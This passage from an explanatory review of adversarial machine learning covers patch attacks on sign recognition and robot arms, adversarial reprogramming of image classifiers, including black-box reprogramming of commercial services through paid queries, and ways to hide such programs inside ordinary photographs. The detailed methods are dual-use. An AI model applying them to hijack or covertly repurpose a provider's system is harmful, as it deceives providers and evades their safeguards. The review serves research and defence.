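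The low speed also helped the cars recognise the signs. A car has six times as long to recognise a sign at 5 mph as at 30 mph, and by the researchers' formula this makes the sign harder to hide. So attacks that failed on the rooftop might do somewhat better in traffic.

A second source of information could also protect a car, since a printed pattern affects only the camera. For example, a map of stop signs would still include a sign that the pattern hides. Maps can't have caused the failed attacks here, because the signs were only temporarily on a car park roof. Wang and colleagues also checked the websites and manuals of 13 car brands with sign recognition, and for 12 of them found no evidence that the system combines the camera with anything else.

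### Robots that turn pictures into movements

A vision-language-action model replaces the separate detector, tracker and planner with one network. It takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bread in the basket", and outputs the movements of a robot arm. A patch that distorts how the network processes the image can therefore change the arm's movements directly, and the patch can stay in view for the whole task.

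Most of the large failure rates come from simulators. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes attacks on OpenVLA, a model of this type, in the LIBERO set of simulated tasks. When the attacker had access to the model, the patches made every task fail. Without that access, the failure rate was 86.0% for patches in the simulated setting and 79.3% in a setting meant to represent physical patches.

In the same tests, the robot failed 23.5% of tasks with no patch and 39.5% with a harmless patch, so any unfamiliar picture in the scene caused some failures. An earlier black-box attack had failure rates of 42.3% and 39.3% by the paper's figures, about the same as the harmless patch, but it would have looked fairly effective if compared only with the no-patch runs.

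The best physical evidence comes from *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), which reports 50 trials per condition on a real robot. The robot's two tasks were to put a bottle into a pot and to move a toy tiger from one bowl to another.

| Test | Setting | Failures without a patch | Failures with a harmless patch | Failures with an adversarial patch |
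|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hidden in Plain Sight*, white-box | Simulator | 23.5% | 39.5% | 100% |
| *Hidden in Plain Sight*, black-box | Simulator | 23.5% | 39.5% | 79.3% to 86.0% |
| *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks*, bottle | Real robot | 28% | – | 88% |
| *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks*, tiger | Real robot | 42% | – | 92% |

The physical trials compare attacked runs only with normal ones, so the mere presence of a patch may have caused some of the extra failures. The failure rate rose by 50 to 60 percentage points, far more than the 16 points that a harmless patch added in the simulator, though the two set-ups differ. The attackers needed partial access to the model. They used internal signals that link parts of the image to the instruction, and a record of the first part of the robot's movements.

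Other physical results are demonstrations. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a real Franka arm stopped when the researchers put a printed patch in front of its camera, resumed its task when they took the patch away, and stopped again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the patch made the arm stop, but it comes from one task. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports that a patch made without access to the target model made every test run on a real robot fail, including three trials with the patch in different places.

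An attacker may not need precise control over what the robot's cameras see. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested an adversarial object on robots with several cameras and found that it lowered their success rate by 14.3% to 18.6% even when only one camera could see it. The effect was larger when that camera was on the robot's wrist than when it was overhead, probably because the wrist camera supplies more of the detail needed for the task. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) describes a single patch tested on five robot control models. The attacker chooses which object the robot will mishandle by placing the patch with it.

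A real robot has some protection that a simulated one lacks. According to *When Robots Obey the Patch*, errors in a simulator pass almost directly into the robot's actions, whereas a physical arm smooths its path and has some mechanical slack, which can partly correct a bad command. Most tasks still failed in the 50-trial tests.

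## Can an image make a classifier perform a different task?

A patch can make a classifier report a toaster, but it can't get the classifier to do useful work. In their 2018 paper on reprogramming, Elsayed and colleagues tried to make an ImageNet classifier perform a different task by giving it a small picture inside a frame of coloured noise. With the right frame, the classifier's answers showed how many squares the picture contained, or which handwritten digit it was. The method worked on all six networks they tried. They didn't change the networks' weights, but they had to know them to compute the frame.

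### From a wrong answer to a new task

The attacked network computes a function f, which takes a photograph and returns one of 1,000 ImageNet labels. The attacker wants a different function g, which takes a small image x̃ and returns, for example, the digit written in it. The attacker therefore needs two conversions. The input map h_f turns the small image into an image the network accepts, and the output map h_g turns the network's label into an answer to the new task. The attacker adjusts the input map until

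h_g( f( h_f(x̃) ) ) = g(x̃)

holds for as many small images as possible. The part of h_f that the attacker learns is the adversarial program, one fixed pattern that goes with every input.

The attacker trains a program on examples with known answers and can then use the network on images whose answers they don't know. A targeted attack, by contrast, requires the attacker to choose an answer for each image in advance.

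Developers already reused trained networks for new tasks through transfer learning, which normally changes some of the weights, often in the last layer. An outside attacker can change only the input. Elsayed and colleagues compare their method to "weird machines", a security term for carefully built inputs that make a computer run code of the attacker's choosing. They note that the comparison is limited because the attacker redirects the neural network but gains no access to the computer that runs it.

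### The frame and how to train it

The program P and the complete image X_adv are

P = tanh(W ⊙ M)

X_adv = X̃ + P

W holds one adjustable number for every pixel value of the full image. M is a mask with 0 where the small image goes and 1 everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ multiplies W and M entry by entry, which leaves the centre of the program blank. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, to which the software also rescales pixel values before they enter the network. An entry of 0.5 in W becomes 0.46, or about 186 on the scale of 0 to 255. X̃ is the small image placed in the middle of an otherwise empty full-size image.

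No ε limits the perturbation, because the result doesn't have to pass for a normal photograph. The mask isn't essential either. Elsayed and colleagues blanked out the centre only to make the pictures easier to interpret.

To find W, they minimised

−log p( h_g(y) | X_adv ) + λ·‖W‖²

where y is the correct answer to the new task. In this formula h_g goes from the new answers to ImageNet labels, the reverse of its direction in the definition above, and the paper uses one symbol for both. The first term is the usual loss, computed for the ImageNet label that stands for the correct answer. The second penalises large entries in W, to stop the program from fitting peculiarities of the training images. The weight of this penalty, λ, was 0.01 or 0.05 in the main experiments. The optimiser was Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, and it adjusted only W.

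### Counting squares with the names of fish

In the simplest task, each small image measured 36 by 36 pixels and contained between one and ten white squares with black borders. Each square was 9 pixels wide and occupied one of 16 positions in a four-by-four grid. The small image sat in the middle of a 299 by 299 image. It took up 3,888 of the full image's 268,203 values, which left 264,315 for the program.

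The first ten labels in ImageNet's list, mostly fish, stood for the number of squares. "Tench" meant one, "goldfish" two, "white shark" three and "tiger shark" four, and so on up to "ostrich" for ten.

Suppose the first training image contains four squares, and the network gives "tiger shark" a probability of 0.001, for a loss of 6.9. As in training a patch, the optimiser shifts every value in the frame slightly to make "tiger shark" more probable. The next image contains ten squares, and the same frame has to produce "ostrich". A frame that always pushed the network towards "tiger shark", as the sticker pushed it towards "toaster", would get one count right and nine wrong. To lower the average loss, the optimiser has to find a frame that makes the label depend on what is in the centre.

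After training, the attacker pastes a new picture into the frame, reads "ostrich" and writes down ten. The network does nearly all the computing.

The researchers trained a separate program for each network and tested it on 100,000 random images. Accuracy ranged from 97.6% to 99.99%. However, 16 positions allow only 58,650 arrangements of one to ten squares, so the test must have contained repeats. Training probably covered most of the arrangements too, since on Inception v3 it ran for 100,000 steps of 200 images each. The result shows that one frame can make a network sort tens of thousands of pictures into ten groups, but not that it would work on arrangements missing from the training data.

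### Why a linear model cannot be reprogrammed

The fast method treats a network as roughly linear over a short step, but reprogramming can't work that way. Elsayed and colleagues give a short argument for this. A linear model's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, which here are the small image x̃ and the program θ:

score = v_x·x̃ + v_θ·θ

The program is the same for every small image, so the second term is a constant. The attacker can raise or lower all the scores together by choosing θ, but this does not change the weights v_x, which determine how the model treats the small image.

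For example, suppose three small images contribute 1, 2 and 3 to a linear model's score, and the attacker wants the model to pick out the middle one. The attacker can move the cut-off between any two of them or push all three to the same side, but cannot make the middle image score highest.

Now let the number pass through two units that output zero whenever their sum is negative, as many units in modern networks do. The network adds the first unit's output and subtracts twice the second's. The program contributes −1 to the first unit's sum and −2 to the second's:

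| Contribution of the small image | Linear model, program adds −1.5 | Two units, no program | Two units, with the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −3 | 0 |

With the program, only the middle image scores above zero. The last two columns have the same weights and differ only in the constants. The program changed what the network detects by changing the points at which the units switch on.

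The argument proves that some nonlinearity is necessary, but not that it is enough. A linear model could still be useful to some attackers. The attacker cannot supply missing weights, but can shift one constant for each possible answer, so a model with ten answers has ten constants to shift. If the model's weights already happened to suit the new task, shifting those constants might be all the attacker needed to do.

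In the networks Elsayed's team attacked, each unit in the first layer receives input from only a few neighbouring pixels, so units near the centre receive nothing from the frame. Units in later layers draw on larger areas, which lets the frame influence how the network processes the digit or the squares.

Adding a fixed pattern to the input is equivalent to changing the constants, or biases, in the first layer. Elsayed and colleagues cite two earlier findings that make it more plausible that such a limited change could give a deep network a new function. Raghu and colleagues had shown that, for some network settings, the number of different output patterns a network can produce as its input moves along a single line grows exponentially with the network's depth. Li and colleagues had found that developers can often train a network to high accuracy even when they let its weights vary in only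 a few directions.

### Digits and photographs

The other two tasks used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, and CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide in ten classes, such as trucks, birds and aeroplanes. Both came with separate test images, so a program could not score well just by fitting the training examples. They used the same ten ImageNet labels as the counting task, so random guessing would score 10%.

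| Network | ImageNet top-1 | Counting | MNIST test | CIFAR-10 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 78.0% | 99.93% | 97.53% | 69.11% |
| Inception v4 | 80.2% | 99.99% | 96.46% | 66.83% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 80.4% | 99.94% | 97.44% | 67.19% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 77.8% | 97.63% | 95.34% | 62.10% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 77.0% | 98.43% | 96.64% | 63.01% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 75.6% | 99.66% | 94.96% | 58.58% |

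On MNIST, the programs were almost as accurate on new digits as on the ones they were trained on (97.5% and 97.8% for Inception v3). This rules out memorisation and shows that the programs don't depend on the exact pixels of the small image.

CIFAR-10 was much harder. Accuracy was far above chance but close to what the researchers would expect from a fully connected network, which does not use the layout of an image. An ImageNet network has learned much about photographs, but the program used only part of that knowledge. Elsayed and colleagues could not tell whether a better program exists or whether no frame can make the network do the task well.

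The Inception networks did better than the ResNets on counting and CIFAR-10, but architecture may not be the only reason, because the CIFAR-10 programs for the Inception networks were trained on 300 images per step and those for the ResNets on 180. The programs for the ResNets had broad, smooth textures that those for the Inception networks lacked, which suggests that each program exploits features of a particular design.

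*Exploring Adversarial Reprogramming*, a blog post from July 2018, describes an independent attempt to reprogram a smaller network, ResNet-18. A program trained much like the original, but blurred during training, reached 96.81% accuracy on MNIST. The original result therefore doesn't depend on one team's code or on very large networks.

The post also shows that accuracy depends on the choice of output labels. With ten arbitrary labels, the reprogrammed ResNet-18 scored 61.84% on CIFAR-10. The author then ran the CIFAR-10 training images through the network, noted which ImageNet labels each class tended to receive, and assigned each of the 1,000 labels to the class it fitted best. Accuracy rose to 67.63% in less than half as many passes through the data. But this made the new task similar to the original one, since a network that labels a picture of a truck "trailer truck" is doing what it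 was trained to do. Elsayed's team avoided this problem by using the names of fish and birds, whatever the picture showed.

### What the controls rule out

Elsayed and colleagues tested three possible explanations for these results. The networks might have been unusually fragile, digits might resemble things in ImageNet photographs, or the frame might be able to exploit any large network, trained or not.

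#### A network trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training barely affected reprogramming on MNIST, though it should have hindered the attack if the attack relied on a network's sensitivity to small perturbations. When reprogrammed, an adversarially trained Inception v3 reached 97.52% accuracy and the ordinary version reached 97.53%, a difference of one digit in the 10,000-digit test set.

*Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* suggests three reasons why adversarial training didn't help. The program is much larger than the perturbations used in that training, it aims to give the network a new function rather than cause a particular mistake, and the defence may work only on the kind of images the network was trained on.

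The program for the adversarially trained network was trained for 100,000 steps with a weaker penalty on W, while the other was trained for 60,000 steps. Reprogramming the adversarially trained network may therefore have been somewhat harder, even though the final scores match. The experiment also covers only one such network, so another form of training might still offer some protection.

#### Digits with their pixels scrambled

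One simple explanation is transfer learning. A network that has learned to recognise edges and curves in photographs could use the same features to read digits. To test this, the researchers rearranged the pixels of the digits and the CIFAR-10 images, which destroys the edges and curves but keeps the information.

| Network | Shuffled MNIST | Shuffled CIFAR-10 | Ordinary MNIST, untrained network |
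|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 97.09% | 55.78% | 45.39% |
| Inception v4 | 97.15% | 56.18% | 18.61% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 96.83% | 55.07% | 11.35% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 96.91% | 56.24% | 10.32% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 96.78% | 56.12% | 17.56% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 97.17% | 56.14% | 93.25% |

Four of the six networks classified the scrambled digits more accurately than the normal ones, so for MNIST, the program doesn't depend on the new images resembling photographs.

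The CIFAR-10 result is less clear. Scrambling the images lowered accuracy by 2 to 13 percentage points, most in the Inception networks. All six networks scored within about one point of each other on scrambled images, so their different scores on normal ones probably reflect how well each program could use the structure of a photograph. The true drop in accuracy may be larger, because the researchers tuned the training settings for the scrambled images on held-out data and report no such tuning for the normal ones.

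An earlier version of the paper concluded that transferring knowledge between the two kinds of data does not explain reprogramming. The version published in 2019 added the scrambled photographs and accordingly softened the conclusion to "does not completely explain," which fits the evidence better.

#### Networks that have learned nothing

The last column of the table comes from networks of the same designs with random weights. If the frame and the architecture were enough, these should have worked too. Four of them scored between 10% and 19%, and untrained Inception v3 reached 45%. The ResNet-18 in the blog post behaved similarly, with 44.15% when untrained and 97.87% when trained. (In that pair of tests the author resized the digit instead of framing it.)

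Training on ImageNet made most of these networks easier to reprogram. But ResNet V2 50 reached 93.25% with random weights, only about 2 points below its trained version. A network therefore does not have to learn anything about photographs before an attacker can reprogram it. The paper gives only one result per design, so it's unclear whether ResNet V2 50 differs from the other networks in some relevant way or just had a lucky set of random weights.

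Elsayed and colleagues conclude that the network's original task is important, but they also suggest that random weights may be badly scaled, so that signals shrink or grow as they pass through the layers and give the optimiser little useful information. Later experiments supported this explanation by showing that untrained networks with suitable starting values can be reprogrammed too. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) describes a related analysis in which success depends on the size of the average gradient with respect to the input. The low scores may therefore reflect a failed search for a program rather than the absence of one.

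### Small, faint and hidden programs

A frame of bright noise that fills almost the whole image is easy to spot. Elsayed and colleagues tried three ways to make the program less visible, all with Inception v3 and MNIST.

They first reduced the number of pixels the program could use. With 55% of the image, the network classified 96% of the digits correctly, and with 24% it classified 95% correctly. With only 5%, or about 4,500 pixels, accuracy fell to 83%. Classifying digits therefore didn't require most of the image, although a harder task might need more.

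They then kept the program at full size but let it change each pixel value by at most 3%, 6% or 10%. If these are percentages of the full range of 0 to 255, they correspond to an ε of about 8, 15 and 25, similar to the range in the printing experiments. A program this faint is hard to see, but the digit in the middle of the picture is still obvious.

To hide the digit as well, they scattered its pixels across the image in a fixed order, mixed them with the program, and added the result faintly to an ordinary photograph:

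P_X = α·tanh( shuffle(X̃) + W ⊙ shuffle(M) )

X_adv = clip( X_ImageNet + P_X )

The same shuffle applies to the digit and the mask, so the program occupies exactly the pixels that the digit does not. The factor α makes the digit and the program faint, and the clip function keeps every value within the valid range. The result looks like a normal photograph to a person, but the network's label identifies the digit.

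Accuracy ranged from 77% to 96% across the faint and hidden versions. The lowest figure is still far above chance, but it means the classifier misread almost one digit in four.

In the hidden version, the researchers picked one photograph at random and used it for every digit, so the program had to work on only one background. This is a weakness on a large scale, because an attacker would submit what looks like the same photograph thousands of times. Elsayed and colleagues note that choosing the photograph carefully, or hiding the data in a more complex way, might improve the attack.

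### What the attacker had to have

The experiments gave the attacker the network's weights, many labelled examples of the new task and considerable computing power. For CIFAR-10, training a program for one of the Inception networks took 300,000 steps on six graphics processors, or 90 million images counting repeats. The finished program takes little computation to run, but someone with the resources to make it could train their own classifier instead. This weakens the suggestion that attackers might reprogram a company's model to steal computing time.

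In a guest post on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, Alex Shepherd quotes the researchers' reply to reviewers that "one can perform this attack with ease". That is a fair description of the method, since others soon wrote their own versions even though the team released no code. It doesn't apply to attackers who lack the model's weights, because the 2018 experiments did not test that case.

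The formula also requires inputs that can change by small amounts, as pixel values can. Because words cannot, *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018) had to replace the added pattern with a different kind of transformation to make the idea work on text.

Programs trained for one network may be useless on another. *Exploring Adversarial Reprogramming* tested the digit program for ResNet-18 on AlexNet, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. These networks labelled almost every image a "jigsaw puzzle", whatever digit it contained. A patch that transfers poorly may still cause errors, which can be enough for an attacker, but a program is useful only if it makes the network match ten different labels to the right digits.

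The same author photographed one framed digit, a 5, with a phone and gave the photo to ResNet-18, the network the program was made for. The correct output was "Egyptian cat", the label that stood for 5, but the network returned "jigsaw puzzle" again. One photo is weak evidence, and the author had not trained the program to work when photographed. The obvious way to try that would be to average over many simulated views during training, as Athalye's team did for the turtle.

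## Is reprogramming mainly a threat or a way to reuse models?

Elsayed and colleagues presented reprogramming as an attack, but later researchers mostly used it to adapt models without retraining them. The threat is real but limited. One team made commercial image services perform a medical task through their ordinary interfaces for $4 to $32 per attempt. But the team paid for every query, and the services were only modestly accurate at the new task.

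### The dangers named in 2018

Elsayed's team considered the theft of computing power the most direct danger. In their example, an attacker reprograms a cloud photo service's classifier to solve captchas, the puzzles websites use to block automated sign-ups, and uses it to open spam accounts. They saw another major danger, that an attacker could make a provider's system perform a task the provider's ethical rules forbid. They also mentioned turning AI assistants into spies or spam bots.

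Stealing computation saves money only if the service is free or costs less than running a model elsewhere. The captcha attack also needs labelled captchas for training, a service that returns its classifier's outputs, and high accuracy. If a captcha has six characters and errors are independent, a program that reads 95% of characters correctly would solve 74% of captchas. At 69% accuracy, the best result in 2018 on small photographs, it would solve 11%.

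A more plausible motive is to run tasks the provider forbids, because the attacker gains whenever the provider's model is better than any they could run themselves. The attack works only if the provider doesn't notice, however, and the 2018 experiments showed that hiding a program lowers its accuracy.

The idea of hijacking an assistant was a conjecture about recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Some of these can in principle compute anything a computer can. An attacker who found inputs that make such a network add one to a counter, subtract one, and move its attention when the counter reaches zero could combine those inputs into larger programs. Elsayed's team did not test the conjecture.

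### Reprogramming a service from outside

The 2018 method needed the network's weights, which a hosted service keeps private. Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, removed this requirement. Their method uses only the confidence scores that a service returns, and estimates the gradient by trial:

estimated gradient = average over q random directions U of b · [ f(W + βU) − f(W) ] / β · U

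Here f is the loss, W holds the program's adjustable numbers, β is a small step and b is a scaling factor. If a random nudge to the frame lowers the loss, the optimiser moves the frame in that direction. With q = 25, the optimiser makes 26 queries each time it uses a training image.

Tsai's team tried this on services from Clarifai and Microsoft. For the autism task, the input was a map of correlations between activity in different brain regions, and the output had to indicate whether the person had an autism diagnosis.

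| Service's original task | New task | Queries | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai: flag gore, drugs and nudity | Autism, yes or no | 23,800 | $23.04 | 67.32% |
| Clarifai: flag gore, drugs and nudity | Diabetic eye disease, five grades | 26,400 | $31.68 | 72.75% |
| Microsoft: recognise traffic signs | Autism, yes or no | 10,230 | $20.46 | 67.80% |

(The paper's text gives 69.15% for the last row.) The autism test set had only 104 people, so these accuracies have a margin of about 9 points either way. The researchers had set up the Microsoft model themselves, but Clarifai's was an existing product.

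These tests show that an outsider can use a commercial classifier for a new task. They don't show theft, because the researchers paid between a tenth and a fifth of a cent per query and would have to keep paying for every new scan. A service that returned only a label, without confidence scores, would be harder to reprogram this way.

During training, an attacker sends the service thousands of images with almost the same frame, a pattern the provider could look for. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* reports that nobody had proposed a defence against black-box reprogramming by 2022, so it tests one designed for attacks that only cause errors.

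Tsai and colleagues studied reprogramming for medicine, where labelled data is scarce. In their main autism experiment, with data from 1,034 people, they reprogrammed an ImageNet ResNet-50 without access to its weights and reached 70.33% accuracy. Fine-tuning the same network, or training it further on the new data, gave 52.88%. That is a weak baseline, because answering "no autism" every time would score 51.4%. The best specialised method they compared scored 69.40%, and a one-point difference is within the sampling error. Reprogramming therefore matched a purpose-built method, which is notable for a network trained on everyday photographs.

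### What decides whether it works

Reprogramming can fail on tasks that look easy. In *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021) tried to reprogram a small network trained on handwritten Chinese digits to classify the Arabic digits of MNIST. It got 19.1% right, while AlexNet, trained on ImageNet photographs, reached 90.1% on the same task.

Their explanation starts from the fact that one program has to serve every image. Each training image i has its own gradient gᵢ, which shows how changing the program would affect that image's loss. The optimiser can follow only the average, g. If the loss were linear and each entry of the program could move by at most 1, the largest possible fall in the loss would be ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in g. Zheng's team therefore measured how well the gradients agree:

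r = ‖g‖₁ ÷ average of ‖gᵢ‖₁

With two images and a program of two pixel values, gradients of (2, −1) and (1, −2) average to (1.5, −1.5), and r is 1 because both gradients have the same sign at each pixel. If the second gradient is (−2, 1) instead, the average and r are both zero, because any change that improves the result for one image worsens it equally for the other.

Across 14 combinations of network and task, r had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy when measured after training, but no significant correlation when measured before. On the MNIST task, r fell from about 92% to about 5% during training for the two networks trained on Chinese digits. At the start, a network tends to put nearly all the unfamiliar images into one or a few classes, so most gradients point away from the same wrong answer. The gradients begin to conflict once the program has to separate the digits.

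Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, object that the correlation after training is unsurprising and that it is unclear how anyone could use it to predict success. They are right about prediction, since anyone who has finished training a program can test its accuracy. It is more useful to know that reprogramming worked best on large networks trained on large, varied datasets and given a simple new task. Similarity between the old and new tasks didn't help. Larger programs worked better, and one ImageNet network's accuracy on MNIST rose from 70.6% to 90.6% when the width of the program area grew from 64 to 224 pixels.

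#### Untrained networks, revisited

In Zheng's tests, as in most of the 2018 tests, networks with random weights performed poorly. Englert and Lazić traced much of this to batch normalisation, a type of layer that keeps signals at a stable scale by using averages recorded during training. An untrained network has no recorded averages, so these layers use the software's default values, which leave the signals unchanged. They passed 50 images of random noise through each network to give these layers realistic averages, then froze each network entirely.

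| Untrained network | MNIST accuracy, 2018 | MNIST accuracy, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 45.4% | 90.2% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 93.3% | 88.8% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 17.6% | 90.9% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 10.3% | 72.0% |

This supports the suggestion by Elsayed's team that badly scaled signals caused the low scores. The comparison isn't exact, because the 2022 study also combined image and program differently. Englert and Lazić enlarged the digit to the full size of the program and blended the two, with the digit contributing 4.6%, which generally worked better than framing the digit with the program. Trained networks still scored higher, at 95% to 98% in 2018, and none of these studies reprogrammed an untrained network for a task as hard as sorting photographs.

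Englert and Lazić also proved that a program exists for a simple kind of random network. It has one hidden layer of k units, and each unit outputs zero when its input is negative. The new task is to separate two classes of noisy black-and-white patterns, one the negative of the other. With a_j as unit j's output weight, w_j as its input weights and φ as the pattern for the first class, the sign of

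a_j · (w_j · φ)

shows whether the unit pushes the output towards the right answer or the wrong one. The program leaves the helpful units alone and lowers the input to the harmful ones so that they contribute less. To set every unit's shift independently, the attacker has to solve k equations, which is possible if the network has at least as many input values as hidden units. The expected accuracy approaches 100% as the number of input values grows, provided that the patterns aren't too large or too noisy.

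Their second theorem shows that training can destroy this flexibility. If the two classes in the original training data are very cleanly separated and training continues indefinitely, every hidden unit either becomes negligible or ends up pointing in one of two directions. For some new tasks, no program then does better than guessing. For any fixed assignment of labels, this result covers only tasks on one side of a dividing line, so an attacker who can swap the two labels after seeing the task might avoid the problem. The theorem also concerns tiny networks, and Englert and Lazić leave open whether long training has the same effect in large ones.

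### From adversarial program to visual prompt

Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, dropped the language of attack and called the added pattern a visual prompt. Their prompt was a border 30 pixels wide, added over the edges of an enlarged image instead of surrounding a small one. They mainly tested it on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with sentences such as "This is a photo of a dog", so the user doesn't need to use unrelated labels, such as fish, to represent numbers.

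Across 12 datasets, CLIP's average accuracy was 54.2% with text alone and 78.2% with the border added. A linear probe, which trains a new final layer on the model's internal signals, reached 83.1%. Most of the 24-point gain came from three datasets (house numbers, satellite images and counting objects) where CLIP's accuracy had been low. On photographs of food and pets, the border lowered accuracy by about a point.

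On ordinary image classifiers with arbitrarily assigned labels, the method scored about 40 points below a linear probe. This set-up is the closest to the 2018 one, so the result suggests that reprogramming in its original form is a poor substitute for normal adaptation when the user has access to the model. Bahng's team thought the method was more promising when the user controls only the input. They imagined a pedestrian wearing a pattern that makes them more visible to cars, the opposite of the cardboard patch that hid people from a detector.

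Much of the later progress came from better ways of translating the model's answers, as *You Only Reprogram Once* (2026) describes. The 2018 method assigned old labels to new ones arbitrarily. Tsai's team chose the labels that the model already gave most often to each new class, which added roughly 3 to 5 points. A 2023 method updated the assignment repeatedly while the prompt was being trained. Bayesian label mapping replaced one-to-one assignments with a table of probabilities, so that "trailer truck" and "minivan" could both count towards "vehicle", with different weights. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (2026) also argues that one-to-one assignments can miss such relationships. *You Only Reprogram Once* goes further by using the model's complete output, and needs only one pass through the new data.

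These methods also change what reprogramming means. A table that weighs all 1,000 outputs is a small trained classifier, so less of the new skill has to come from the pattern in the image. Views of the risk have changed too. *Attribute-based Visual Reprogramming for Vision-Language Models* (2025) states that its method has "no potential negative impact" because it improves classification with CLIP. That is too confident, since a better classifier can also be used for harm.

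### Can a language model forecast electricity demand?

In *Time-LLM*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to time series such as hourly electricity use, using a frozen language model, Llama-7B. They cut each series into short pieces and trained a layer to express each piece as a mixture of "text prototypes", which are blends of the language model's word vectors. A piece that rises and then falls might combine prototypes related to "up" and "down". The language model receives these mixtures after a written description of the data and the task, and a trained output layer turns its response into a forecast. Training changes about 6.6 million parameters, or 0.2% of the total. The average squared error was 1.4% lower than that of PatchTST, a specialised forecasting network.

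That small advantage leaves open whether the language model contributes anything. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) removed the language model, or replaced it with a single small layer, and retrained the rest. They tested three simpler versions on 13 datasets with two error measures each, and at least one version beat Time-LLM in each of the 26 comparisons.

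The perfect score comes from choosing the best of three alternatives in each comparison. In the paper's table, the version with no replacement layer won 16 comparisons, lost 9 and tied one. The paper's rerun of Time-LLM also had a higher squared error than the original paper reported on all eight datasets the two papers share, and the original figures would have beaten the best simpler version on six of them. The results therefore cast serious doubt on the need for a language model, but they don't prove that it is unnecessary.

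Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, attribute such negative findings to limited tests. In a study covering 8 billion observations, they found that language models improve forecasts, especially on kinds of data the system was not trained on. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review, calls the evidence mixed. It warns that researchers who change other components when they remove the language model are testing a different system.

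### Programs, soft prompts and written instructions

A user can also give a language model a new task by writing an instruction or by training a soft prompt, a short series of vectors placed before the text. Bahng and colleagues argue that prompting and adversarial reprogramming serve the same purpose under different names. Both leave the model's weights fixed, change the input and, if necessary, translate the output. For example, a model that fills in blanks can judge a film review if the user adds "The film was ___" and counts "great" as positive.

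| | Adversarial program | Soft prompt | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user adds | Pixel values | Number vectors | Words |
| How the user finds it | Training on examples | Training on examples | Writing and trying it out |
| Can a person read it? | No | No | Yes |
| Can it go through the normal input? | Yes | Usually not | Yes |

A soft prompt is more like an adversarial program than a written prompt is, because both are trained using gradients. But using a soft prompt requires access to the model's internal inputs even after training, since an ordinary text interface accepts only words. An adversarial program is part of an image, which anyone can upload.

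A written instruction works because the model has learned what the words mean, and the same sentence can work on many models. An adversarial program doesn't rely on shared meaning, so it can make the label "ostrich" stand for ten squares. But a program that made one network classify digits failed on three others. An attacker who wants a modern assistant to write spam can therefore start by asking in plain words. The provider then has to rely on the model to refuse or on other safeguards to catch the request.

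## Do adversarial images also mislead people?

Nobody can compute how a person's answer responds to each pixel of a picture, so an attack on people has to rely on transfer from neural networks. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues perturbed images to fool ten networks at once, then showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. People made a few more mistakes per hundred images than when the same perturbations were upside down. Later studies found a small effect even when people could look for as long as they liked, and a far larger one with perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks, though it is debatable whether those last pictures still showed their original subjects.

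### Ten networks and an artificial retina

Adversarial images that fooled one model could also fool very different ones, which suggested that the perturbations carry some real information about the target class. Stronger attacks had also begun to produce patterns that people could recognise, such as the toaster sticker.

Volunteers can't be expected to know ImageNet's narrow classes, so Elsayed and colleagues merged some of them into six broad ones and paired these as pets (dog and cat), hazards (spider and snake) and vegetables (broccoli and cabbage). A network's probability for "dog" was the sum of its probabilities for all the breeds. For each photo, the attack minimised

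J(X) = −log P_ens(target | X)

P_ens(y | X) ∝ exp( average over k of log P_k(y | X) )

Here P_k is the probability from network k, and ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The attack took repeated steps of 2 up to ε = 32. A pattern that exploits a quirk of one network raises the combined probability only slightly, because the other nine don't respond to it. For the main test, the researchers kept only images that fooled all ten networks.

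They also put an extra layer in front of each network to imitate the eye, which sees fine detail only near the point it is looking at. The layer works out each pixel's angle θ from the centre of gaze and removes any detail finer than

r(θ) = min(αθ, β)

The blur therefore grows with the angle until it reaches a fixed maximum. The resolution figures came from measurements of the macaque visual system. Because the attack computes its gradient through this layer, detail that a person would miss does not help it.

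Elsayed and colleagues suspected that both the layer and the number of networks mattered, but they checked this only by looking at versions of one cat photo. The cat looked less like a dog when they removed the layer or used fewer networks.

The attack made two networks outside the ensemble assign its target class to 57% to 89% of images. It succeeded slightly more often on the network that had gone through adversarial training than on the ordinary one.

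### 63 milliseconds and two buttons

The experiment had 38 participants. Each sat 61 cm from a screen in a dim room and looked at a cross. A photo then appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns of 20 milliseconds each. These patterns, called masks, interrupt the brain's processing of the photo. The participant then pressed one of two buttons, for example "cat" or "dog".

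The short exposure caused people to make mistakes even on clean photos, so a small change in accuracy would show up. It also made the comparison a little fairer, because it left the brain little time to use its many feedback connections, which the networks lacked.

Each session mixed four kinds of picture:

| Condition | Example in a cat-or-dog session | Largest change (ε) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
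| image | A clean cat photo | None | Gives the normal error rate |
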